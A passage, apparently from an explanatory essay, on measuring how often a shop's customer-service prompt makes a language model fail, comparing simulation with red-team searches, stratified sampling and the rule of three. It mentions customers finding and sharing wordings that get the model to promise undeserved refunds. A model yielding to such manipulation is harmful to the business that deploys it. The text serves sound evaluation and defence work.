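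The shop can copy this method cheaply by running last month's complaints through the new prompt. For an edit as small as "Be brief.", it should also record last month's failure rates, because they may forecast the new prompt's failure rates just as well.

### Searching for the worst input instead

Because these estimates are expensive and uncertain, the shop might do better to look for complaints that make the prompt fail, which developers call red teaming. An afternoon's search can find a failure that wouldn't appear in a million ordinary outputs, and it gives developers an example to use in fixing the problem. If a failure is unacceptable no matter how rarely it happens, one example is enough to reject the prompt.

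Jones and colleagues reply that a search can find a failure so rare that it would never come up in practice, and can miss a common one by looking in the wrong place. Williams and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem. For failures whose rates had changed substantially, OpenAI's collection of prompts that had caused trouble in the past correctly predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for the simulation.

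The objection is even weaker when the goal is to judge a prompt change. With enough searching, the shop would probably find one complaint that gets the model to promise an undeserved refund under the old prompt and another that does so under the new one. It would then know that both prompts can fail, which it could have assumed, but not which fails more often. If the search took longer on the new prompt, that might be because the new prompt fails less often or because the searcher was unlucky.

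A search can still help estimate a rate if the shop uses it to decide where to sample. Suppose the search suggests that refund promises arise mainly when customers ask for money, which they do in 10% of complaints. The shop draws 3,000 replies to such complaints and finds 15 failures, a rate of 0.5%, which contributes 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. The shop also needs to sample replies to the other 90% of complaints. If it draws 1,000 and finds no failures, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would add as much as 0.27 percentage points to the overall rate. Most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from these complaints, so the shop should sample more replies to them next.

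An estimated failure rate is less useful when people have a reason to cause the failure. Customers benefit from refund promises, and one who finds a wording that produces them may post it online. Later complaints will then differ from last month's, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise within days even if the prompt stays the same. For promises of money, the shop should therefore search for bad cases as well as estimate their rate, and have an employee approve any reply that offers a refund.
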